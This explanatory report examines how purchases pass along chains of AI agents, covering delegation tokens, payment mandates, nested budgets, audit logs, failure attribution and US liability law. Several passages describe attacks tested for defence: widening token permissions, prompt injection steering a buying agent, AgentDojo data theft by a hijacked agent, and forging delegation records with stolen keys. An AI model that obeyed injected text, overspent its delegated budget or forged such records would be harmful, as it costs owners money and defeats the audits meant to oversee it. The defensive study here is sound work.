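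Prakash tried to widen a token's permissions 100 times, by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry, and the software rejected every attempt. In a wider test with 100 attempts at each of six attacks, it rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks. They have no field for delegation depth or purpose, so they missed a handoff beyond the permitted depth and one with no stated purpose. Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, so the results are better evidence that the software follows its rules than that a determined attacker couldn't get round them. The checks took about 2.4 milliseconds of a 2.7-second delegation, nearly all of which was spent running the language model.

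OAuth token exchange can record the original chain in nested "act" entries, so Prakash's claim that it leaves no record is also too strong. The advantage of the Agent Identity Protocol is that a seller must check the whole chain and each holder can narrow the authority on its own.

The budget in such a token is a fixed limit that each seller checks without counting earlier purchases, so it doesn't cap total spending. The temporary sub-agent could show its ten-cent token to twenty sellers and spend ten cents with each, for a total of $2, and every seller would see a valid token. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

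### What payment mandates cover

A mandate is closer to a purchase order than to a pass. The leading design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds: a checkout mandate, which the seller checks, and a payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment. When the owner won't be there to approve the final purchase, the assistant's $40 order would run roughly like this:

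1. The assistant drafts "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a maximum price and a list of allowed sellers.
2. The owner reads and approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The signed mandates include the assistant's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The assistant chooses the research company, which signs an offer with the final price.
4. The assistant signs "closed" mandates for that exact offer.
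5. The research company and the payment companies each check that the purchase meets the owner's conditions.
6. They return signed receipts.

The conditions can include a total budget over several purchases. Unlike the budget in Prakash's token, this one requires somebody to add up earlier payments before approving the next. (The documentation defines the maximum price of a single purchase as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 in one example, so two companies could interpret the same limit differently by a factor of 100.) Developers can also define new conditions, such as one that requires a republishing licence, as long as they specify how to check them.

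AP2 covers only the first purchase. Version 0.2 notes that one agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but puts this "outside the scope of the current specification". The research company could use AP2 to buy from the broker, but that would be a new transaction with the research company as the buyer. AP2 links a checkout to its payment but defines no link from the $25 purchase back to the $40 purchase that caused it. The owner's republishing condition would therefore apply to the $25 purchase only if the research company wrote it into its own mandate.

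Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent has a similar limit, because its record of a purchase has no layer in which the buyer's agent authorises a second agent. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, this single tamper-resistant record combines the buyer's verified identity, the buyer's instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The project overview in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent* describes two modes. In the immediate mode, the buyer confirms the final purchase, and the agent only forwards it. In the autonomous mode, the buyer sets conditions and ties them to one agent's key, and that agent chooses the products and adds the last layer of the record. Mastercard expects later versions to make delegation more explicit.

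### How nested budgets work

Suppose a parent agent has $100 and starts three sub-agents, each with a limit of $50. If the software checks each sub-agent only against its own limit, together they can spend up to $150 of the owner's money. Attenuation holds at each handoff, since each sub-agent's limit is smaller than the parent's, but it doesn't keep total spending within the parent's $100.

A nested budget fixes this by making the sub-agents' limits come out of the parent's money:

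1. The software keeps three numbers for every agent: its limit, what it has spent and what it has reserved for its sub-agents. The rest is free.
2. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the software reserves the sub-agent's limit from the parent's free money. If there isn't enough, it refuses.
3. Before a sub-agent pays for anything, the software checks the price against that sub-agent's free money and refuses any overspend.
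4. When a payment goes through, the software debits the sub-agent and every agent above it. For each ancestor, the amount moves from "reserved" to "spent", so that it doesn't count twice.
5. When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent money becomes free for the parent again.

With the same three sub-agents, called A, B and C, the parent's account would look like this:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
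|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| A gets $50 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| B gets $50 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C asks for $50; refused | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| A spends $30 | $30 | $70 | $0 |
| A finishes and returns $20 | $30 | $50 | $20 |
| C asks for $20; approved | $30 | $70 | $0 |

Several recent systems use parts of this method. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, reserves each sub-agent's limits from the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for everything the sub-agent spends. *L3M* (2026), a system for running trees of agents, treats a sub-agent's budget as a loan from its parent. It rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan when the sub-agent retires.

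*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the method works at any depth, starting from the bottom of the tree. An agent with no sub-agents can't exceed its own limit. An agent higher up has limit *B*, spends *c* itself and gives its sub-agents limits *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. If *c* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*, and no sub-agent's branch exceeds its limit, then the agent's whole branch stays within *B*. The same reasoning applies to each agent above it, up to the owner's own agent.

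A shared pool can also protect the total, without reserving money for each sub-agent. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges each use of a resource to the agent and all its ancestors. Under that rule alone, A, B and C could all keep limits of $50, and the software would stop them when their combined spending reached $100. This leaves no money idle with a sub-agent that doesn't need it. But A and B might spend so much that C runs out halfway through a job, so reservation suits work that is useless unless it is finished.

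### Where the accounting goes wrong

Sub-agents can overspend a shared budget if they request money at the same time. Suppose $30 is left and two sub-agents each ask to spend $20. If the software checks both requests before recording either, it will approve both, for a total of $40. Wang's design prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one step, with no other request in between.

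Prices can also be unknown in advance. Model providers charge for the text a model writes, and the length of an answer isn't known until the model has finished. *Agent libOS* reserves the maximum before the call and settles the actual amount afterwards. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, limits the length of the next answer to the tokens that remain. It doesn't include model prices, so developers who want a limit in dollars have to supply the charges themselves.

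*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a subtler error caused by timeouts. A sub-agent might send a $15 payment and then stop responding. The software assumes it has failed and returns the $15 to the parent, which gives the money to a replacement. If the replacement spends it and the first payment then goes through, the two sub-agents have spent $30 from a $15 allowance, even though every reservation and refund looked correct at the time. The remedy is to keep the money reserved until the payment's outcome is known. An owner may have to wait for a refund, but that seems better than paying twice.

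Ordinary programming mistakes can defeat these limits. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent −$50 from a $100 budget would have left the parent with $150. The next version fixed the error.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets. In the paper's remedy, which uses the programming language Rust, splitting a budget destroys the original and creates two smaller ones that add up to the same total. A program that tries to use the original again won't compile. This works inside one program but can't stop another company's agent from spending money through a different account.

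Wang's protocol similarly protects the owner only if agents have no way to sign a payment except through the software that checks the budget. An agent that could reach the signing key directly could ignore every limit. Wang has built the protocol and expects it to block unauthorised payments, but presents this as a hypothesis to test and has no results yet.

### Depth caps and other ceilings

Many systems also limit depth, as coding agents already do by default. Prakash's protocol allows three delegations unless the owner chooses another number. If buying the dataset counts as an ordinary purchase, the market report needs only two, from the assistant to the research agent and from the research agent to the broker's agent. Wang's limit is five, and the owner must also sign a certificate for every new sub-agent. This signing requirement would stop a chain from lengthening without the owner's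 knowledge, but it would be tiresome for anyone whose agent starts dozens of sub-agents an hour.

A depth cap is a crude way to limit spending. If the cap allowed only one delegation, the research agent couldn't pass the job to the broker's agent, but the assistant could still spend the whole $100 on something useless. A cap is better at preventing runaway spawning, provided another limit restricts how many sub-agents each agent may start. Between companies, a cap also depends on each company reporting the chain's depth honestly. The broker could buy the dataset in its own name, starting a new chain at depth 1, and the dataset service would have no reason to object.

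*Bounded Agents* sets six ceilings for a session: the depth of the chain, the total damage the agents could do (the "blast radius"), the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across domains, and the cost of computing. Each ceiling can be lowered but not raised along the chain, and any damage budget already used by the agents above a sub-agent counts against it too. No ceiling limits the dollar value of purchases. A non-refundable x402 payment would presumably count as one irreversible effect, whether it was for $15 or $1,500.

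The ceilings address dangers that neither a budget nor a depth cap would catch. The research agent might have permission to read the owner's confidential plans and to message suppliers. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they would let the agent leak the plans. *Bounded Agents* can prohibit the combination for the whole session.

To simulate an attacker who had already taken over the model, one test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, data theft succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the type of work, and never with it. The restrictions also reduced the agents' success at their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Separate tests covered 99 delegation chains at depths from 2 to 8. The guarantees depend on trusted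 software that tracks the whole session. A single company can run this software itself, but a research company, a broker and a dataset service would have to agree to share it.

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes limiting chains by their members' reliability instead. Agents would be tested on how well they follow instructions under pressure, and only those in the top two of five tiers could start sub-agents. A chain would have the tier of its weakest member, so a broker's unreliable agent would disqualify the whole chain from demanding work, however good the other agents were. This would stop an agent from using a better agent's tier to get work it doesn't qualify for. But the weakest member's tier may still overrate the chain, because reliable agents can lose an instruction as they pass it along and do worse together than any one of them would alone.

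### Permission and judgement

None of these mechanisms can detect a bad purchase. If the assistant pays $40 for a poor report, every signature will still be valid and every budget will balance. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can fully prevent *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a product page, change its behaviour. A manipulated agent may therefore choose a bad product, and the mandate's conditions only limit how much the owner can lose.

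Adding a check against the task's stated purpose helps but doesn't close this gap. In the *Bounded Agents* tests, it reduced the success rate of attempts to manipulate data or transactions from 90.5% to 12.1%. The paper warns that broad categories of action make it easier for an attack to overlap with the task. For example, an attacker who wants a data-buying agent to buy the wrong data needs no permissions beyond those the agent already has for its job.

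The owner can reduce the risk by setting tighter limits and approving any exceptions. But tighter limits produce more approval requests, and Wang warns that somebody who gets 50 in half an hour may start approving them without reading. With a loose daily limit, a hijacked agent could spend the full amount within seconds.

The owner's budget also doesn't limit what a supplier spends from its own account. In the market report as it actually runs, the research company charges a fixed $40 and pays the broker with its own money. A nested budget for the owner would reserve $10 for model use and $40 for the research company, and leave the other $50 free. It wouldn't cover the $25 and $15 payments, so it couldn't stop the broker from buying a dataset that the owner can't republish.

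### Proof at the fourth handoff

The dataset service is at the fourth handoff from the owner. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically, at the third or fourth handoff, which person had authorised which agent to take which action. One reason they give is that no widely used token carries a chain that every seller in it can verify. The other is that, even with such a token, sellers have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. The owner's "legal to republish" might be "commercial redistribution" to the broker and "licence type B" to the dataset service, and software can't check whether one is narrower than another unless somebody has defined how they relate.

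Prakash's protocol can represent a chain of that length, and its code was public before the review appeared. But Prakash's tests ran on a single laptop, apart from calls to a Google model, rather than in a deployment, and no group of competing companies has to accept the tokens. Many tools have lacked much more basic protection. In a 2025 scan that Prakash cites, the security company Knostic looked at about 2,000 MCP servers and found none that checked who was calling.

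More designs have appeared since April. *InterSAGE* (2026), from August, compares five other approaches to delegation chains and adds its own. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), an IETF draft from September, describes a chain in which a person or organisation makes the first grant and each delegator makes a narrower one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September review of 89 sources, is slightly more positive than Otsuka and colleagues, though it isn't limited to long chains. It finds that *few* documented deployments can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. One of the two main gaps it identifies is the lack of limits on the combined effect of many individually permitted actions, as in the example of the three $50 sub-agents.

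A single company can close that gap for its own agents because it controls the account they all spend from. For the market report, the research company, the broker and the dataset service would all have to accept the same kind of token, and the broker would have to pass it on even though the token might reveal who its customer is. Large advertising buyers got sellers to identify themselves by refusing to buy from those that didn't, but nobody yet has that kind of influence over the sale of a $15 dataset.

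## Can a chain be reconstructed after something goes wrong?

Suppose the owner publishes the market report, and the firm that collected the sales figures complains that it never allowed anyone to republish them. An investigator has to work out who hired whom, find the decision that caused the problem, and explain both to the owner. These are separate tasks, since records could prove that the research agent hired the broker without showing which of them dropped the owner's condition. Even a log that did show it might be too long for the owner to read.

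### The record of who hired whom

*SARC* requires six entries for every action an agent takes. For the $15 purchase they might look like this:

| Entry | The $15 purchase |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | owner, assistant, research agent, broker's agent |
| Planner (chose the action) | broker's agent |
| Executor (carried it out) | broker's agent |
| Tool | x402 payment to the dataset service |
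| Authority | up to $25, for last year's sales figures |
| Rules checked | price limit: passed; right to republish: not checked |

The last row would answer much of the complaint. *SARC* also stores the records as a tree, with each agent's actions attached to the handoff that started them. If the research agent replaced the broker's records with a summary such as "the agent bought the data", nobody could tell whose decision it was or on what authority it was made.

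Ordinary logs contain much less. Otsuka and colleagues found that records of calls made through MCP are scattered across the logs of individual tools, with no common trail back to the user's request. A call also carries no reference to the consent or decision that justified it. Some records are also deleted too soon. Claude Code keeps sub-agents' transcripts for 30 days by default, and a complaint about a market report could easily arrive after that.

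### How much of a chain survives

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which the log holds the entire chain of responsibility. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chains an auditor can recover.

The depth figure is easy to misread. A company that logs everything and whose agents only act at depth 1 has 100% completeness and an average depth of 1. If another company's agents act at depth 5 and its log always misses the first handoff, its completeness is zero but its average depth is about 4. Nian and colleagues sensibly use depth only to describe a system, and base the pass mark on completeness.

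The chance of having a complete record falls quickly as chains get longer. If a log captures each of five handoffs with an independent probability of 0.9, it captures the whole chain with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To record 95% of such chains in full, the log would have to capture about 99% of handoffs.

Having both parties record each handoff would achieve that. If each party independently fails to record 10% of handoffs, both miss the same one only 1% of the time, and the five-handoff chain has a complete record 95% of the time. Somebody still has to match the two sets of records, which the first advertising auditors could do for only 12% of impressions. Lapses also aren't usually independent. A broker that keeps no logs leaves a gap in the record of every chain it takes part in, however careful the other companies are.

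A log can also record every action and still omit a field needed to check whether an agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can determine from the log whether an agent broke it. If none of the companies records the dataset's licence, other log entries won't settle the complaint, however many there are.

### What logging costs, and what it can recover

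Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of tests, all using software that members of the group built. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. This is only indirect evidence about record-keeping, though a system that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to keep a trustworthy log.

They also tested a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules, and writes a signed record before the call goes ahead. Over 1,000 calls, this took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay hardly matters. The program blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records document each action well, but they cover only the agent that made the call, the current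 session, and part of the chain above, which isn't enough to reconstruct a long chain.

The remaining test dealt with missing logs. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can then work out which agent wrote which passage of a combined text. In groups of four to six agents, arranged in chains, stars or trees, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test, with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

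This method would be of little use to the owner of the market report. It recovers the order in which passages by different agents appear in the final text, not who delegated to whom. The agents also have to use it from the start, so it would miss a broker that never adopted it. Nor could it trace a table of sales figures that a dataset service copied from its files, because the table contains no choice of words to analyse.

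### Signed ancestry

If the companies in a chain don't trust each other, the investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the records. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which each company's server signs a *hash* of whatever its agent releases. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the output. The language model never holds the signing key. The signed record also points to the record of the agent that delegated the work and states the depth of the chain.

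Signing each record separately isn't enough. If somebody cut the broker's record out of the middle, every remaining signature would still be valid. Liu and Yu compare three ways to tie the records together:

- In a *linked list*, each record contains the hash of its parent's record. Removing the broker's record would leave the next one pointing to something that is no longer there.
- In a *Merkle chain*, each record contains a single hash calculated from all the records so far. A company can use it to prove that one earlier record belongs to the chain without showing the others.
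- In a *co-signed graph*, the two companies on either side of a handoff both sign the same description of it.

| Design | Who signs a handoff between companies | False parent after theft of the child's key | Average ancestry check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | the child | accepted | 0.02 milliseconds |
| Merkle chain | the child | accepted | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Co-signed graph | parent and child | rejected | 0.50 milliseconds |

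The designs differ mainly in the third column. Someone who stole the broker's signing key could create a record stating that a well-known research company had hired the broker, and a dishonest broker could do the same with its own key. This record would pass every check in the linked list and the Merkle chain, because neither requires the supposed customer to sign anything. The co-signed graph also requires the research company's signature, so a false claim fails unless the forger has both keys or the two companies are working together.

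The extra signature requires the parent's server to be online when its agent delegates, and the delegation stops if the server doesn't sign. In a test with a real A2A request, an MCP tool and a small language model, tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with the co-signed graph, 826 with the linked list and 771 with no records. The linked list involves less work than the graph, so part of these gaps is probably variation in the model's speed. All three services ran on one computer.

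Liu and Yu also assume that somebody controls which companies may register a key. If anyone can register, an attacker can sign up as a new company. This assumption fits badly with x402, where an agent can buy from a seller it has just found. None of the three designs can reveal a handoff that a company never declared. A signature shows which company released the figures, but they may still be wrong.

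### Finding the step that caused the failure

If every company opens its records and all the signatures check out, the investigator knows the chain of delegation but still has to find what caused the failure. In what researchers call *failure attribution*, a program searches the log of a failed run for the agent and step responsible.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, so a program can pick the wrong action and still identify the right agent.

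Better logs make it easier to trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures with full records of what each agent received and produced. A program that could search the full records identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When it had only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. In both tests, the program also had the correct answer to the task, which an owner investigating a bad report may not know. Without that answer, the figures with full records were 59.1% and 26.1%.

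A2A hides an agent's internal plan and tools from its client, so the owner of the market report would have little more than outputs to work from for every agent outside the assistant's own software. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, outputs alone aren't enough for a reliable answer.

The best results so far for naming the step come from a program that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained on the internal activity of a language model as it reads a log:

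| Test set | Origin of the failures | Right step named first |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | ordinary runs | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | ordinary runs | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | ordinary runs | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | ordinary runs | 27.0% |
| AFTraj-2K | two-thirds planted by researchers | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | planted by researchers | 91.4% |

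The top four rows are a better guide to real investigations than the bottom two. For AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro, the program was trained on other failures from the same collection. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) also found that planting an error can leave clues that real failures lack. In one system in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in nearly every run. A rule that always chose the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, found the error 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these runs scored just as well, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error.

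AFTraj, which mixes planted and natural errors, shows the same problem. A simple classifier given only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, so nobody knows how much of its 91.4% depends on such clues.

Even so, these programs could already save an investigator time. ReCast's top five choices included the right step in 78.0% of the Captain-Agent failures. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a simpler method named the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When failures and came within three steps in 60.9%. The newest model in the ReCast comparison dates from July 2026, and later models may do better.

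### Why a complete log may not reveal the cause

A log lists what each agent did but usually not which earlier information it relied on. The research agent may have read the owner's condition, a price list and the broker's offer before it placed the order. All three appear in the log, but an investigator has to infer which influenced the order. The mistake may also look harmless. The research agent's request to the broker looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that it should have mentioned republishing.

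Under the standard definition, used in Who&When, a step caused the failure if correcting it and re-running the rest of the task would have led to success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. But an agent may act differently each time it runs, so one successful re-run is weak evidence that the step was the cause. When Chen and colleagues let a program re-run parts of failed tasks, its accuracy in identifying the step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Outside a test environment, the dataset service may also have changed its prices or withdrawn the data before the re-run.

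Researchers don't agree on which agent to blame. Suppose the broker's agent received the republishing condition and ignored it, and the assistant was supposed to check the licence but didn't. Under the Who&When definition, the broker's agent caused the failure because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the assistant, because the failure was still avoidable until the assistant missed its check. Both answers are reasonable. An engineer might fix both steps to prevent a repeat, but an owner seeking a refund needs to know which company to ask.

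### Can a person read the result?

The closest evidence comes from Who&When, a collection of 184 failures that three experts labeled for research. The experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Each failure therefore took roughly 25 minutes of expert time. At any normal hourly rate, that would cost a good part of the $50 the owner paid for the report, and might exceed it.

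Agreement between experts seems to fall as runs get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement on the critical step, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming tasks averaging 120 steps. The programming tasks may have been harder to judge, so length isn't necessarily the reason. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, agreement on a similar scale was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

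These people were trained annotators working with tidy records from a single system. An ordinary owner working from four companies' logs would presumably do worse, but none of these studies tested that.

*SARC* uses the term *attribution dilution* for a log that is complete but unreadable. After enough handoffs, every action has a named agent, yet nobody can see how each action relates to what the owner asked for. A tree of records preserves that relationship but doesn't make it easy to read. With OpenClaw set to its maximum of five layers, and five sub-agents for each agent, a full tree would hold 3,905 sub-agents, and a one-page report from each would fill several books.

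Somebody, or some program, therefore has to write a summary. For the market report, a useful one might be four sentences long:

You paid a research company $40 for data that you could republish. The company paid a broker $25, and the broker paid a dataset service $15. The company's agent didn't mention republication in its request to the broker, and the dataset's licence forbids it.

The summary's first sentence depends on records from three companies, the third on the exact message the research agent sent, and the fourth on the licence. If each sentence links to the record behind it, the owner can read the summary and an expert can check it. Without those links, the summary is one more handoff in which information may get lost, especially if a language model wrote it.

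The summary should also show how strong the evidence is. *RAILS* grades every piece of evidence, and no significant payment or refund may rest on evidence below a level the parties chose in advance. An agent's own report of what it did could then carry less weight than a receipt from another company.

### Disclosing less than everything

Few companies in the chain would want to hand over such records. The broker's records contain its supplier's name and its margin, and the research agent's messages may contain other customers' plans. Logs can also include personal data, which European law requires companies to keep to a minimum. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest redaction, restricted access and encryption, but they haven't tested whether records protected this way would still be good enough for an audit.

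A modest option is to seal the records and open them only if there is a dispute. The broker gives its customer a hash of the purchase record on the day of the sale and keeps the record. If there is a complaint, the broker shows the record to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the customer's copy to check whether the record has changed. The broker has to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, because a hash of the price alone could be matched by trying every likely price. The owner gets an answer without learning the supplier's name, provided that both sides trust the auditor and the broker hasn't deleted the record.

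*Zero-knowledge proofs* go further, because they let a company prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Otsuka and colleagues describe using them for credentials, so that an agent shows only the attribute the other side needs. The broker might prove that it holds a licence permitting republication while hiding the seller and the price. This works only if somebody the owner trusts has signed the licence in a form that software can read.

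Such a proof would have been most useful before the purchase, when the research agent could have refused any dataset without one. It is less useful for investigating an unexpected failure, because it covers only what somebody thought to check. If the figures turn out to be false rather than unlicensed, a proof about the licence won't help. The investigator would then need the underlying records, and the broker would have to decide whether to open them.

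## Who is legally answerable for a distant sub-agent?

Suppose the investigator establishes that the research agent dropped the republishing condition and that the dataset's licence forbids republication. The owner still must find out which company owes it a refund, and whether the firm that collected the figures can demand compensation from the owner. A complete record of the chain helps prove a claim, but agency law, payment rules and contracts determine who has to pay.

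### When an agent may appoint a subagent

Human agents have long hired other agents, so the law already has rules for doing so. The standard American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of court-made law that judges often follow. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (which can be a company) agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

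Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority. The authority is *actual* if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the appointment. It is *apparent* if an outsider reasonably believes this, also from what the principal has said or done.

Suppose an owner hires a procurement firm to buy data in the owner's name and allows it to use local brokers. A broker the firm appoints is legally a subagent. Any agreement the broker makes within its authority binds the owner, and the broker owes duties to both the owner and the firm. The firm must also answer to the owner for the conduct of every broker it appoints, so the owner can take any complaint about a broker to the firm.

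If the firm had no authority to appoint a subagent, the broker normally has no legal tie to the owner. According to the legal services company UpCounsel, such a subagent answers only to the agent who hired it and can recover its fee only from that agent.

Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent isn't responsible to third parties for the sub-agent's acts. A Californian who lost money through the broker might therefore have a claim against the broker or the owner but not against the procurement firm. The statute covers only claims by third parties, so it doesn't change what the firm owes the owner.

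### Which handoffs add a legal link

Software can't be an agent in this sense. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a binding contract even if no human reviews the deal. So if the assistant orders $40 of research, the owner is probably bound by the purchase.

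The legal chain therefore links only people and companies. If the assistant starts a chain of ten sub-agents, each starting the next, the last one has a depth of 11. They all run under the owner's account, and the legal chain is no longer than before. If the tenth sub-agent then hires the research agent, the legal chain gains one link, between the owner and the research company.

The research company probably isn't the owner's agent in the legal sense either. It sells a finished product at a fixed price, and the owner has no control over how it does the work. That makes it a supplier, and the broker a supplier's supplier, so section 3.15 doesn't apply to them. The owner has to rely on its contract with the research company. If the company promises data that can be republished and delivers something else, it has broken that contract, even if its supplier made the mistake.

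Each company in the chain thus answers mainly to its own customer, and a claim moves along the chain one contract at a time:

| What went wrong | Who broke a promise to its customer | Who should end up with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant left the condition out of the $40 order | none of the three suppliers | the owner, unless the assistant's supplier has to pay |
| The research agent left it out of its request to the broker | research company | research company |
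| The broker's agent ignored it when choosing the data | research company and broker | broker |
| The dataset service promised a right it didn't have | all three suppliers | dataset service |

In principle, whoever dropped the condition bears the loss, which is a sensible result. But this assumes that every company can be identified, has enough money to pay and has a contract that doesn't limit its liability. It also assumes that somebody will pursue the claim. Nobody would go to court over $15, and it is hard to sue a company known only by a wallet address.

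The firm that collected the figures has no contract with the owner. But the owner published the figures itself, so it can't escape the firm's complaint about their publication by saying it had never heard of the dataset service. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on the country. US copyright law doesn't protect bare facts such as sales figures, so the firm might have to sue the dataset service for breaking its licence instead. EU law separately protects databases that took a substantial investment to compile.

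### When a payment counts as authorised

Payment disputes raise a narrower question, which is whether the owner's bank or card issuer has to return the money. US law has different rules for different kinds of payment:

| Payment | Main rules | If an agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank transfer or debit card | Regulation E | the consumer pays, unless they have told the bank to stop accepting that agent's transfers |
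| Credit card | Regulation Z | the cardholder pays, but a consumer may dispute goods or services not delivered as agreed |
| Commercial payment order | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | the customer pays if the bank followed an agreed security procedure |

Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions* in Regulation E, from the CFPB (the federal consumer finance regulator), a transfer is unauthorised only if someone without actual authority started it and the consumer got no benefit from it. A transfer by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login doesn't count as unauthorised. In the official commentary's example, a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and the consumer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank. If an assistant with a $100 budget spent $400 from its owner's bank account, the owner would be liable for the whole $400.

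Nobody wrote these rules with AI agents in mind. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software can't be the person who exceeded the authority. A bank could treat the transfer as the consumer's own act, or treat the company running the agent as the person with access, and the consumer seems to bear the loss either way.

The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers this point largely settled in the banks' favour. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes the law's application to agents as uncertain, even though the association's members would benefit from Goodwin's reading. It also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

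A hijacked agent is a harder case. Regulation E protects a consumer whose credentials a thief obtained by fraud, but in a prompt injection attack the thief may steer an agent that has the credentials without ever obtaining them.

Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a cardholder who hands over a card is again liable when the other person overspends. The extra protection comes from the right to dispute a purchase that the consumer didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes, and that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice may be tempted to describe it as a failed delivery.

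A business that owns an agent has fewer rights than a consumer. Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. The $50 cap does apply to business credit cards, but an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to other terms. Under Article 4A, a commercial payment can bind the customer even if nobody authorised it, as long as the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A company whose agent passes the bank's checks will therefore struggle to recover its money from the bank.

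The owner of the market report can't use any of these rules to dispute the $25 or the $15, because the research company and the broker made those payments from their own accounts. Those companies may have little protection themselves if they paid in digital tokens. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that federal payment law may not cover some or all cryptocurrency transactions.

Depth could matter in a different way if agents passed the owner's card details down the chain. Regulation E makes consumers pay for transfers by someone *they* gave access to. A consumer who gave a debit card number to the assistant's supplier, and never agreed to anyone passing it on, would have a better argument against paying for a transfer the broker made with it. This is an inference from the regulation's wording, which courts may read differently.

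### Private rules, and disputes with the agent's supplier

Card networks often promise more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks have voluntarily waived all cardholder liability for unauthorised transactions. American Express goes further by promising to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Visa requires companies that offer purchasing agents to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects private arrangements like these to decide how companies classify and dispute agents' purchases long before courts or legislatures do.

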